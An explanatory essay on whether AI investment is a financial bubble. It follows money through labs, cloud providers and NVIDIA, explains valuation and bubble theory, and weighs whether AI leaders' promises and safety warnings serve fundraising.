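# Is AI investment a financial bubble, and do AI leaders promise future riches to justify present spending?

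## What is being spent on AI, and what would make it a bubble?

Artificial intelligence companies sell access to models, which are computer programs that write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks. Training and running a model requires buildings full of specialised chips, and since about 2023 a handful of very large technology companies have spent heavily on them. Most of the income expected to repay that spending has yet to arrive. Critics call the boom a financial bubble, a period in which an asset's price is well above the value of the cash it will ever pay its owner. Defenders point to sales that double within a year and to enormous profits at the firms that make the chips. Both sides can be looking at the same figures, which mostly measure spending. Since a bubble is defined by prices, using those figures to identify one requires a theory of what a share is worth.

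### Following a dollar

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that develop the most capable AI models (OpenAI and Google DeepMind are others). It spends much of its money on compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) draws on the company's S-1, the document a firm files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. By Zinner's reading, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. For every dollar from customers, it therefore needed at least one more from elsewhere, mostly from investors. In the first half of 2026, these costs fell to 55% of revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion for the six months.

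Anthropic rents much of its compute from hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and hire out computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts its minimum commitment to them at $276.2 billion: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay for this capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the hyperscalers deliver it. The total is about eight and a half times Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have made no such commitment and can leave at any time.

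A hyperscaler has to build a data center before it can rent out the computing power. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a typical AI campus costs $8.2 billion. It draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use. Roughly 68% of the money goes to chips and other computing equipment, 27% to the building and 5% to the extra power supply.

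A large part of those 68 cents goes to NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double the figure a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Production costs were a quarter of revenue, and after running costs and tax, 56 cents of every dollar remained as net income. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre sales, and smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses for $47.5 billion.

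Much of the investor's dollar becomes NVIDIA's profit, which shows that customers are buying chips but not that AI is profitable. NVIDIA's revenue is its customers' cost, but NVIDIA books a sale more or less at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over the equipment's useful life as a yearly charge called depreciation. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet, Google's parent, telling investors that its servers and networking gear generally last six years. On that schedule, a $60 billion purchase adds $60 billion to the seller's revenue this year and about $10 billion to the buyer's costs. While the build-out keeps growing, the whole chain therefore reports more profit than the cash it earns from outside.

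The outside cash comes from customers, such as a software firm that pays a lab based on how much its programmers use, an office worker with a subscription, or a bank that rents a model through Amazon's cloud. Their payments go to the lab and then to the hyperscaler, which needs them to recover money it has already spent on chips. Some of the money in circulation also comes from companies within the chain, since Anthropic's suppliers are among its shareholders and lenders, an arrangement with its own problems. A lot of money also bypasses part of the chain. Meta builds data centres for its own products and advertising, and Google designs some of its own chips.

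### The size of the spending

The usual yardstick is capital expenditure, spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, adds up five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Together they spent about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion. Fitzgerald leaves Oracle out and works from the companies' own guidance, which rose over the year:

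| Company | Planned for 2026, as of January | Planned for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Early hints all suggest higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely.

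The four firms' combined free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, fell to $62.4 billion over the latest twelve months from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's management told analysts that spreading the spending over 25 years might be "more convenient", but that the opportunity did not allow it. The build-out takes nearly all the cash these businesses generate, which is why lenders now matter to it.

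Only part of this capital expenditure goes to AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud arm, which also does ordinary computing. Some alarming tallies add Amazon's capital expenditure to NVIDIA's revenue and Anthropic's commitments, which counts much of the same money three times.

The figure in circulation for AI spending, 3.6% of US GDP, is easy to misread because it is Van Nieuwerburgh's projected average for 2025–2032 rather than current spending. The projection assumes that builders finish 183 gigawatts of American data centres by the end of that period and keep building more. This would cost $10.3 trillion, or about $1.3 trillion a year, far above the five companies' total for 2026. A rough estimate for the present is about 2.5%, found by dividing $800 billion by a US GDP of a little over $30 trillion. That estimate includes spending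 abroad and on things other than AI, and it omits smaller builders, so it is useful for little beyond the order of magnitude.

### What a share is worth

An asset, most often a share, is in a bubble when people pay far more for it than its future payouts justify. These sums are therefore not a bubble in themselves. A company that spends $8 billion on a campus nobody wants to rent has made a bad investment. High share prices can lead to more building because they let a company raise money cheaply. But a company can also overbuild when its shares are cheap, and investors can overpay for shares in a company that builds nothing.

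Economists call the benchmark fundamental value, which is the value today of all the cash an asset is expected to pay its owner. Investors mark down future money for the wait and the risk, at a yearly rate called the discount rate. At 8%, $100 that arrives in ten years is worth about $46 today. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of the bubble question using asset-pricing theory, gives the standard form. The analyst forecasts free cash flow for each year up to some horizon, divides the figure for year t by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate, and adds up the results. The analyst then adds a "terminal value" for everything after the horizon, marked down in the same way.

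A simpler version shows how fragile the answer is. Let D be next year's payout, and let payouts grow at a constant rate g for ever. The value today is then

D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is smaller than r the series adds up to a finite sum:

P = D / (r − g)

If r is 8% and payouts grow at 4%, the share is worth D/0.04, or 25 times next year's payout. At 6% growth it is worth 50 times, and at 7% it is worth 100 times. Adding two percentage points to a growth forecast that runs for decades doubles the fair price, and adding one more doubles it again. The price is just as sensitive to the discount rate. With growth at 6%, a rise in r from 8% to 9% cuts the multiple from 50 to 33.

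The timing of the payouts also matters. At 4% growth, the first ten years of payouts make up about 31% of the share's value. At 6%, they make up about 17%, and the other five-sixths depends on what happens later. Investors in AI companies rely on distant payouts at least as much as in the 6% case. They are paying for results in the 2040s, and a quarterly report contains little information about those.

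No company can grow at 6% forever in an economy that grows more slowly, because it would eventually be larger than the economy. Careful analysts therefore assume fast growth for some years and ordinary growth afterwards. This makes the formula more stable, but the problem remains in the terminal value, which is the company's estimated worth at the end of the fast-growth years. Wang and Chen warn that for AI firms, small changes in the assumed final profit margin, market share or useful life of equipment can greatly change the valuation.

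### What a bubble is

Wang and Chen define a bubble with the equation P = F + B, where P is the price, F is the fundamental value, and B, the remainder, is the bubble. A share that sells for 50 and has a fundamental value of 25 contains a bubble of 25. The equation doesn't explain why anyone would pay for B, and economists have proposed several explanations.

The best-known definition of a bubble comes from Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote in 1990 that one exists when an asset's price is high today only because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, and fundamentals do not seem to justify it. Investors in a bubble are counting on selling the asset to someone else rather than on the income it pays.

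Investors need not be stupid for a bubble to last. Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson showed in 1982 that one can survive even when everyone knows it is there. The B part of the price pays no dividends, so investors will hold it only if it grows on average at the discount rate. At a rate of 8%, a $20 bubble has to be worth $21.60 next year and about $43 in ten years. If investors also see a 10% chance each year that it vanishes, it has to grow by 20% in every year that it survives, because a 90% chance of a 20% gain and a 10% chance of losing everything average out to an 8% gain. The more likely a crash is, the faster the bubble has to grow until it happens. An asset with a known last day cannot have a bubble of this sort, because nobody would pay extra for it on the last day, so nobody would the day before, and so on back to the present. That rules out the chips themselves, which wear out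 or go out of date in a few years, but not shares, which have no known last day. Wang and Chen think the model is most useful for firms whose valuations depend on raising more money later rather than on current profits, which fits a young lab better than it fits Microsoft.

Other accounts don't assume that everyone reasons well. Investors extrapolate from recent gains or trust their own judgement too much. Pessimists can push the price down by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. But short selling is risky and sometimes impossible, and when pessimists don't do it, optimists set the price. Frontier labs were private companies for most of the boom, and outsiders could not short their shares, so doubts about a lab's latest valuation had little way of lowering it. Professional traders who notice that a price is too high may also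 prefer to profit from its rise for a while rather than bet against it.

Charles Kindleberger and Hyman Minsky described a credit cycle that begins when a new technology or some other shock opens up chances for profit. Lenders finance the rush, rising prices make the borrowers look safe, and the lenders lend more, until some borrowers cannot pay. Wang and Chen note that the AI boom lacks the household debt of a housing bubble, but that the credit cycle becomes more relevant as companies borrow to build. This is the main concern for people outside the market, because a wave of defaults spreads harm beyond the shareholders hurt by a fall in share prices.

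### Fama's objection

All of these definitions depend on F, which nobody can observe. Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the idea that markets price assets efficiently, raised a lasting objection on this basis. Any test of whether the market has mispriced an asset also tests the analyst's own model of the right price. If the market price differs from the model's price, either the market or the model may be wrong.

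If a share trades at 50 times its payout, an analyst who expects growth of 4% might use the growth formula to calculate a fair multiple of 25 and conclude that half the price is unjustified. Another who expects 6% would calculate a fair multiple of 50 and find no bubble. Wang and Chen define "residual exuberance" as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of estimated fundamental value. It is 0.69 using the first analyst's estimate and zero using the second's.

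A crash would not settle their disagreement. Suppose bad news lowers everyone's growth forecast to 4% and the price halves from 50 to 25. The first analyst will feel vindicated, but the second can answer that both prices were fair given what anyone knew at the time. This is awkward for both camps, because most popular arguments about bubbles treat the fall in price as proof of a bubble.

The objection that the model may be wrong blocks one kind of proof, but it doesn't show that prices are right. It also gets weaker as prices become more extreme, and it is a weak defence when no believable pair of r and g supports the price. For example, defending a price of 100 times the annual payout at a discount rate of 8% requires believing that the payout will grow by 7% a year forever, and so that the economy will grow far faster than rich economies usually do. Some of AI's backers do expect that.

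Wang and Chen require several kinds of evidence (valuation, the pattern of price movements, sentiment, new share issues and the payback on investment) and identify a bubble only where all of them indicate one. This is sensible up to a point, but if the five indicators all depend on the same guess about future growth, they are not independent evidence. Statistical tests for explosive growth in prices avoid that guess, but prices can grow explosively simply because profits do, and NVIDIA's net income doubled in a year.

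### Four questions that get mixed up

People who argue publicly about whether AI is a bubble are often answering different questions. "AI is a bubble" may mean that the technology does not do what its makers say, that it does but hardly anyone benefits, or that people benefit but the sellers make no money. Only a fourth meaning, that the sellers make money but too little to justify their share prices, is about a bubble.

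Whether AI can write a program or answer a customer correctly is a separate question from whether it is useful, which depends on what happens when people use it at work. Wang and Chen cite experiments in which ChatGPT helped people finish professional writing tasks faster and with better results, and a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support staff more productive, especially the least experienced. These early studies tested models that are now old. Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in six months is cruder but probably better evidence of usefulness, since customers chose to pay it and can leave at any time.

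A technology can be worth trillions to the people who use it and still earn very little for the shareholders of the companies that sell it. Economists use the term "value capture" for the share of a technology's total benefit that its sellers keep. If several labs sell models of about the same quality, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them, and the benefit goes to the customers.

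Even very large profits do not show that a company's shares are priced correctly. NVIDIA earned $65.3 billion in three months. If investors set its share price by assuming that such earnings will keep doubling for several years, and the earnings stay flat, the shares are too expensive, even though the company is useful and very profitable. The usual example is the internet companies of the late 1990s, whose technology did most of what people said it would do, while many of their shares ended up worth a small fraction of what buyers had paid.

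Sceptics read too much about share prices into a model's silly mistake, and enthusiasts do the same with an impressive result. Either one should change an estimate of g a little, but neither is nearly enough to determine it.

### Why one layer can be overpriced and another not

"AI" also covers many different assets. The chain that the dollar travelled has layers (chips, cloud computing and data centres, labs, and the applications that other firms build on the labs' models), and an investor buys shares in a particular company in one of them. Each layer's revenue is a cost to the next layer. If rival chips forced NVIDIA to halve its prices, its profits would shrink, but the largest cost for hyperscalers and labs would fall. A share in NVIDIA and a share in a lab can therefore be opposite bets on whether that happens, in which case the two prices cannot both be right.

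Competition differs between the layers too. Chip makers can charge a lot while chips are scarce. Wang and Chen consider this the best-supported layer, since the revenue is real, the margins are high and the customers are known. They worry that investors treat the scarcity as permanent. In a shortage, customers sometimes order twice what they need, then drop the extra order when supply catches up. Hyperscalers have other businesses to fall back on, but they do some of their building for fear of losing clients to rivals, and spending that only preserves a company's position adds nothing to its profits. Developers who borrow for decades to build data centres take a risk because the chips change every few years. Labs are growing rapidly but have high costs, and a cheaper model may turn out to be good enough for their customers. Many application companies sell a thin layer of software over somebody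 else's model, and their customers can easily switch.

In May 2026 Wang and Chen concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw the danger mainly in private labs, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and less in the big listed suppliers. Their paper offers a framework and an interpretation of other people's evidence more than new estimates, so its conclusions about each part of the industry are judgements. Its conclusion about labs is also slightly out of date. Anthropic's S-1, published in the autumn, put its compute bill at about half of revenue, which makes it easier to value than a lab that spends two dollars for each dollar it takes in. But Anthropic is only one lab, and the filing doesn't establish whether its shares are priced correctly.

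The layers are priced separately, but their risks are much less separate because they all depend on the same customers. Anthropic's promise of $276.2 billion protects Google, Amazon and Microsoft if Anthropic changes its mind, but not if it cannot pay. If customers left in large numbers, the hyperscalers would order fewer chips from NVIDIA, which has its own supply commitments. These rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing.

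## Do AI leaders promise future riches because they need money now?

A share's value depends on a forecast of growth over decades, and the people best placed to make that forecast for an AI company are usually trying to sell its shares. Many critics conclude that the need for money produces the forecasts. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The costs of building advanced AI come years before the revenue.
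2. A company's current income cannot cover those costs, so investors have to.
3. Investors will pay only if they expect a very large return.
4. The company's leaders must therefore project a very large return, whatever they believe.

Nobody has to be lying for this to work, which is part of its appeal.

### Who makes the argument

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fitted the first two premises almost perfectly in its early years. The journalist Brian Merchant (2024) describes this period in *AI Generated Business*, a report for a research group critical of the industry. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 and realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise in donations. In May 2019 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. He said it had made "a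 soft promise to investors" that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said he actually believed this would happen.

The third premise is mostly arithmetic. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024. An investor who wants 15% a year for eight years needs to about triple their money on average. If they also think there is a 50% chance the shares will become worthless, the company has to be worth about $960 billion if it succeeds. Anyone raising money at that valuation therefore has to describe a company worth close to a trillion dollars, because an honest account of a good software business would not justify the price.

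But some investors have other reasons to invest. Microsoft put about $13 billion into OpenAI in return for a share of OpenAI's sales and the right to use its models. Much of the money reportedly took the form of credits for Microsoft's own cloud. Merchant takes the claim about credits from Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who argues hardest for the second premise and says that AI costs too much ever to pay for itself. Microsoft could profit from nearly any outcome on these terms, so it needed the promise of future riches less than an ordinary shareholder would.

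The second premise has also weakened since 2019. Anthropic's compute bill has fallen to about half of its revenue, and the hyperscalers have paid for most of their construction with their own cash. But the writer Cory Doctorow offers a reason for even rich companies to promise growth. He told Salon (2026) that investors value a company much less once it stops growing. Executives who hold shares then lose money, and the company can no longer use highly priced shares to buy other firms.

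In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender argue that a vague promise of endless abundance attracts private capital and also influences governments, for example towards public support for data centres and limits on AI regulation. Their target is "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. They point out that OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has no short definition, and that a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used a threshold of $100 billion in profit.

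The most recent version of this argument is in *The Infinite Money Trick* (2026) by David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University. OpenAI used its AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Karpf estimates that this cost between $10 million and $40 million, for a prize of $1 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI but a large one for pure mathematics. Karpf argues that OpenAI did it for publicity, because admiring coverage attracts investors' money, which pays for the next feat. In this version, the company makes its promise by demonstration as well as in words, and Karpf grants that the achievement is real.

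### What Altman said when an investor asked

On 31 October 2025 the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how OpenAI, with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue, could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. The commitments covered many years, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion and growing steeply, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (Ma, 2025). He called the spending "a forward bet" on ChatGPT, on renting out computing power, on consumer devices and on AI that automates science. When Gerstner later suggested revenue of $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman suggested 2027 instead.

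People remember Altman's shorter reply to Gerstner, an OpenAI investor, which Fortune (2025) gives as "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer", followed by "enough". Gerstner's question was about fundamental value, but this part of the answer was about price. A ready buyer shows that somebody else will pay, which is equally true in a boom and in a bubble. Weinberg, in *Mixed OpenAI Investor Signals*, observed that four months later Altman had found plenty of buyers. It would be unfair to treat the outburst as Altman's whole case, since the "forward bet" was an answer about earnings.

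Altman has also said things that do not fit this argument. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 he compared the AI boom to the dotcom bubble and said that investors as a whole were "overexcited" about AI. He added at once that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time, so a listener could conclude that the excess lay in other companies. The remark counts against the view that AI leaders say only what raises money, but it is one remark, and OpenAI went on raising money.

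### Necessary, insincere, false or wasteful

Critics often conflate four claims: that the promises are necessary for raising money, that the people making them don't believe them, that the promises are false, and that they waste resources. The four premises support only the first claim, and each of the others needs its own evidence.

Merchant mostly avoids the question of sincerity, writing that many people at OpenAI clearly do believe in AI's risks, but that this is immaterial to how the company uses those risks. *AI Generated Business* instead offers evidence about timing. OpenAI centred its charter on AGI in April 2018, two months after it announced the departure of Elon Musk, thought to be its largest donor. It put AGI in the headline when Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. Yet Merchant notes that the announcement of a $10 billion partnership in January 2023 did not mention AGI.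 ChatGPT was already very popular by then, so perhaps OpenAI no longer needed the word. But that explanation lets the theory that OpenAI promotes AGI when it needs money fit almost any set of dates. OpenAI has also been raising money, or preparing to, for much of its history, so some of its statements about AGI were bound to coincide with fundraising.

Research on founders gives another reason to think that an inflated forecast can be sincere. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of almost 3,000 American entrepreneurs. About 81% rated their chances of success at seven in ten or better, and a third said they were certain to succeed. They had little to gain by exaggerating to a researcher. Gavin Cassar later followed people who were starting businesses and found that they overestimated both their chances of opening and their later sales. Those who had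 prepared financial projections tended to be more over-optimistic about opening. People who think a venture is hopeless rarely start it, so the founders of AI labs are likely to be more optimistic than equally informed people who did something else.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggests that Altman holds back doubts in order to sell. In about May 2024, Marcus wrote that Altman had no major new product and "is selling hope", and criticised Altman for promising AGI without evidence that current methods could reach it. Marcus mainly complained of waste, because money spent on one flawed approach is not available for better approaches to AI or for other ways of helping people. Marcus also wrote that OpenAI had not yet shown a reliable agent, meaning an AI that carries out tasks by itself. That criticism is now out of date, since such agents do a good deal of professional programming.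 The complaint about waste does not depend on it, because a working product can still cost more than it is worth.

Two and a half years later, sceptics object to different claims. In September 2026 Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, accepted that programmers find AI tools very useful and that AI itself isn't vaporware (a product advertised but never delivered), but wrote that the promised AI future is. In November Karpf told Benjamin Riley (2026), in *Back to the Futurity*, that AI had kept passing tests that would have been surprising a year or two earlier. Karpf still called the companies' stories about the future obviously false, and joked that Anthropic's valuation requires AI to become 90% of the world economy and Anthropic 90% of AI. Those figures are exaggerated, and because AI has repeatedly surprised Karpf, Karpf has some reason to be less sure about where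 its progress will stop.

In *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, Doctorow (2026) thinks that AI can't do the jobs companies want it to do, but that an investor need not believe in AI to think it a good investment. A company with few competitors can replace its staff with a worse automated service and keep its customers, because they have nowhere else to go. If so, the promise to investors could come true even though the promise to the public would be false.

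### How much should a promise count?

People often conclude from a motive to exaggerate that a statement is worthless, or even that the opposite is probably true. Probability theory gives a more exact answer. The odds that a claim is true, after someone has made it, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(they say it, if it is true) / P(they say it, if it is false)

Suppose an investor sees a 20% chance that a lab will become hugely profitable. If the leaders of labs that become hugely profitable predict it 90% of the time, and other leaders do so 10% of the time, hearing the prediction raises the investor's estimate to 69%. If the figures are 95% and 60%, because almost everyone needs money, the estimate rises only to 28%. If every leader makes the prediction regardless, it stays at 20%. A motive to exaggerate can make the prediction worthless as evidence, but it can't lower the estimate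 below 20%. A critic who thinks the chance is lower needs other evidence, such as the lab's accounts.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it at the time. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much of it a listener can believe. Suppose a founder knows the company's true prospects, scored from 0 to 100 with every score equally likely, and wants investors to guess 10 points too high. If investors took exact scores at face value, the founder would add 10. Investors would learn to subtract 10, the founder would add more, and precise reports would become useless.

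A founder can still give a believable rough report by saying only whether the score is above or below 30. Investors then guess 65 or 15, the middle of each range. A founder with a score of exactly 30 would like them to guess 40, which is equally far from both guesses, and so has no reason to prefer either message. Founders with lower scores do better by admitting it, because 65 is further than 15 from the guess they want. If the founder wants the guess to be 25 points too high, no message is believable. The model is artificial, but it suggests why forecasts become vague when the speaker's interests are far from the listener's. It also suggests why a founder who will need money again in a year, and doesn't want to disappoint people before then, deserves a little more trust than one who is selling their whole stake.

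A costly signal can be more informative than a promise. Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that an action conveys information if it is much harder for a weak candidate to take than for a strong one. The standard example from finance is a founder who keeps a large stake instead of selling it. Anthropic's huge compute commitment also looks like a costly signal, because a company that expected few customers would be foolish to sign it. But if Anthropic failed, its shareholders could lose only what they put in, and its suppliers would bear much of the remaining loss, so the commitment is a weaker signal than its size suggests.

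The Navier–Stokes proof easily passes Spence's test, because OpenAI's previous model could not produce it and a lab with a poor model could not have bought the result at any price. But the proof demonstrates mathematical ability, and investors need to know about profit. Karpf makes a similar point about new AI assistants that companies run at a loss, arguing that they work well but that this reveals little about what they will cost at scale or who will pay for them.

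The argument that AI leaders promise riches because they need money also applies to too many companies to identify the bad ones. A drug developer may spend ten years without a product, and it too must project a large return. Merchant compares OpenAI with Uber and WeWork, two start-ups that lost money for years while promising to transform transport and offices. Uber reported its first annual operating profit for 2023, and WeWork filed for bankruptcy in the same year. Both had needed to make big promises, so an investor could not have used that need to choose between them.

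### Promises that help to make themselves true

A forecast about a company can change its future. If investors believe that a lab will lead the industry, they give it the money to buy compute. Researchers want to work there, and customers are more willing to build on its models because they expect it to survive. Altman acknowledged part of this in the exchange with Gerstner when he said that revenue might fall short of forecasts if OpenAI could not get enough compute. Merchant describes talk of AGI as a tool for recruitment, sales and investment. In a November 2015 email about OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that there was a lot of value in "having the public root for us to succeed".

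Sociologists have studied such promises since the 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Harro van Lente described how a promise turns into a requirement. Engineers say that something is possible, others make plans that assume it, and the engineers then have to deliver or fall behind. The usual example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. Chip companies used it as a timetable, and what they spent to meet it helped keep the forecast accurate for decades.

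A high share price can raise a company's fundamental value, which complicates the definition of a bubble. A lab with expensive shares can raise money cheaply and use it to build the product that justifies the price. A sceptic who says in advance that the shares are too expensive might have been right if investors had listened and withheld their money, but may be wrong because they funded the lab anyway.

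Belief in a lab's promises can fund a data centre, but it cannot make a training method work or make a customer renew a contract that does not pay off. It also helps one lab partly at the expense of others, since they cannot all recruit the same researcher. Raghu Garud, Henri Schildt and Theresa Lant argued in 2014 that the projections a new venture uses to win support also become the standard by which its backers later find it disappointing. A lab that responds with a larger promise postpones that disappointment.

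### What the law allows

In the United States, it is fraud to sell shares by lying about something important, whether the company is private or listed. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of defrauding investors in Theranos, a private blood-testing company, after hearing evidence that she had misled them about what its machines could already do.

Courts are more lenient about statements about the future. They usually dismiss claims over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, on the ground that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A chief executive who says that AI will create huge value faces little legal risk, but a court can check a predicted profit margin for next year against the company's internal forecasts. Leaders therefore have a legal reason to make promises about civilisation rather than margins, which may explain some of the vagueness that Hanna and Bender dislike.

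Since 1995, U.S. law has also given companies a safe harbour from private lawsuits over their forecasts. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* covers projections of revenue, earnings and capital expenditure, as well as management's plans. Investors who sue over such a forecast lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. As written, either condition is enough, so a careful warning can protect even a forecast that its author doubted. The company has no duty under this provision to update the forecast later. The government can still bring a case, because the protection applies only to private lawsuits.

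Alphabet and Microsoft can use this safe harbour because they already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It does not cover private labs that do not file these reports, or statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's S-1 is therefore not covered unless the SEC makes an exception by rule. Judges have also developed the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which can protect a forecast if specific warnings come with it. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that private companies can use this defence too.

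The law is strictest about the S-1. A company is liable to buyers for important false statements in it, even if the mistake was innocent. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that a company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion or left out facts that undercut it. Sincerity therefore matters here, though it doesn't for Merchant. The SEC's "gun-jumping" rules also restrict what companies may say around an offering. Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reports that the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May that he would welcome reform of the rules, which had not been updated for more than 20 years. For now, a number in an S-1 deserves more weight from investors than the same number on a podcast.

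### Are warnings of catastrophe also sales talk?

Some critics argue that AI leaders' warnings, like their promises, help them raise money. Merchant argues that AI is more attractive to managers who hope to use it to save on labour if they think it might be all-powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI held back a text generator that it considered too risky to release in full, but let reporters try it. This brought OpenAI more attention than anything since its founding, and a month later it announced the for-profit arm that would let it take investors' money. The case shows that a warning can be good publicity, but Merchant does not show that this one persuaded anyone to invest.

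In a similar case in April 2026, Anthropic limited access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which published Merchant's report, called this a "strategic announcement" and objected that the restriction kept independent experts from checking Anthropic's claims. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. Anthropic's warning was therefore at least partly accurate, and it was probably also useful to the company.

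Events in September 2026 are harder to explain as marketing. On 9 September a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and another former employee called the account broadly accurate. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the danger that called for slower development. Steve Howell (2026), who is hostile to the companies, admits in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards* that this is the opposite of what one would expect from firms that hope to list at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Howell thinks they are desperate. That is possible, but a theory that explains confidence as salesmanship and alarm as desperation doesn't predict which of the two AI leaders will express.

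The resignations are the strongest evidence of sincerity. People who leave a lab shortly before it lists its shares may be giving up a lot of money, and they have no obvious reason to advertise a company they are accusing of recklessness. Their departures show that some insiders are afraid, but not that the fear is justified or that executives who stay share it.

Marketing also makes it hard to explain which leaders warn about AI. By the end of 2023, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos had all dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, though their companies stood to gain at least as much from hype as those whose leaders gave warnings. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, with far more money at stake, he was saying that people would probably not go extinct and that things would be great. If warnings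 sold AI to investors, one would expect them to have become stronger as the sums grew. Warnings may help a small lab attract idealistic researchers, then become a nuisance once it has large customers.

Anthropic itself treats its warnings as a business risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the S-1 lists "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" as possible results of its position on safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also tells investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither passage is strong evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because companies list every danger they can think of to make later lawsuits harder to win. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90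 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) shows how long these lists can get. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors.

Another reply is that the warnings benefit the companies whether or not the companies believe them. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals and to gain influence over regulation. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, says that the narrative leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". The economic reasoning is sound. A $20 million safety audit would take less than a thousandth of the annual revenue of a company like Anthropic, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. A slowdown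 that binds every lab would also hurt the leaders less than it seems to, because they would keep their lead and could spend less on the race. A lab that slowed down alone would sacrifice much more, which would make its warnings more credible. Karpf finds it maddening that Amodei asks the world to slow down while Anthropic opens its own biology laboratory.

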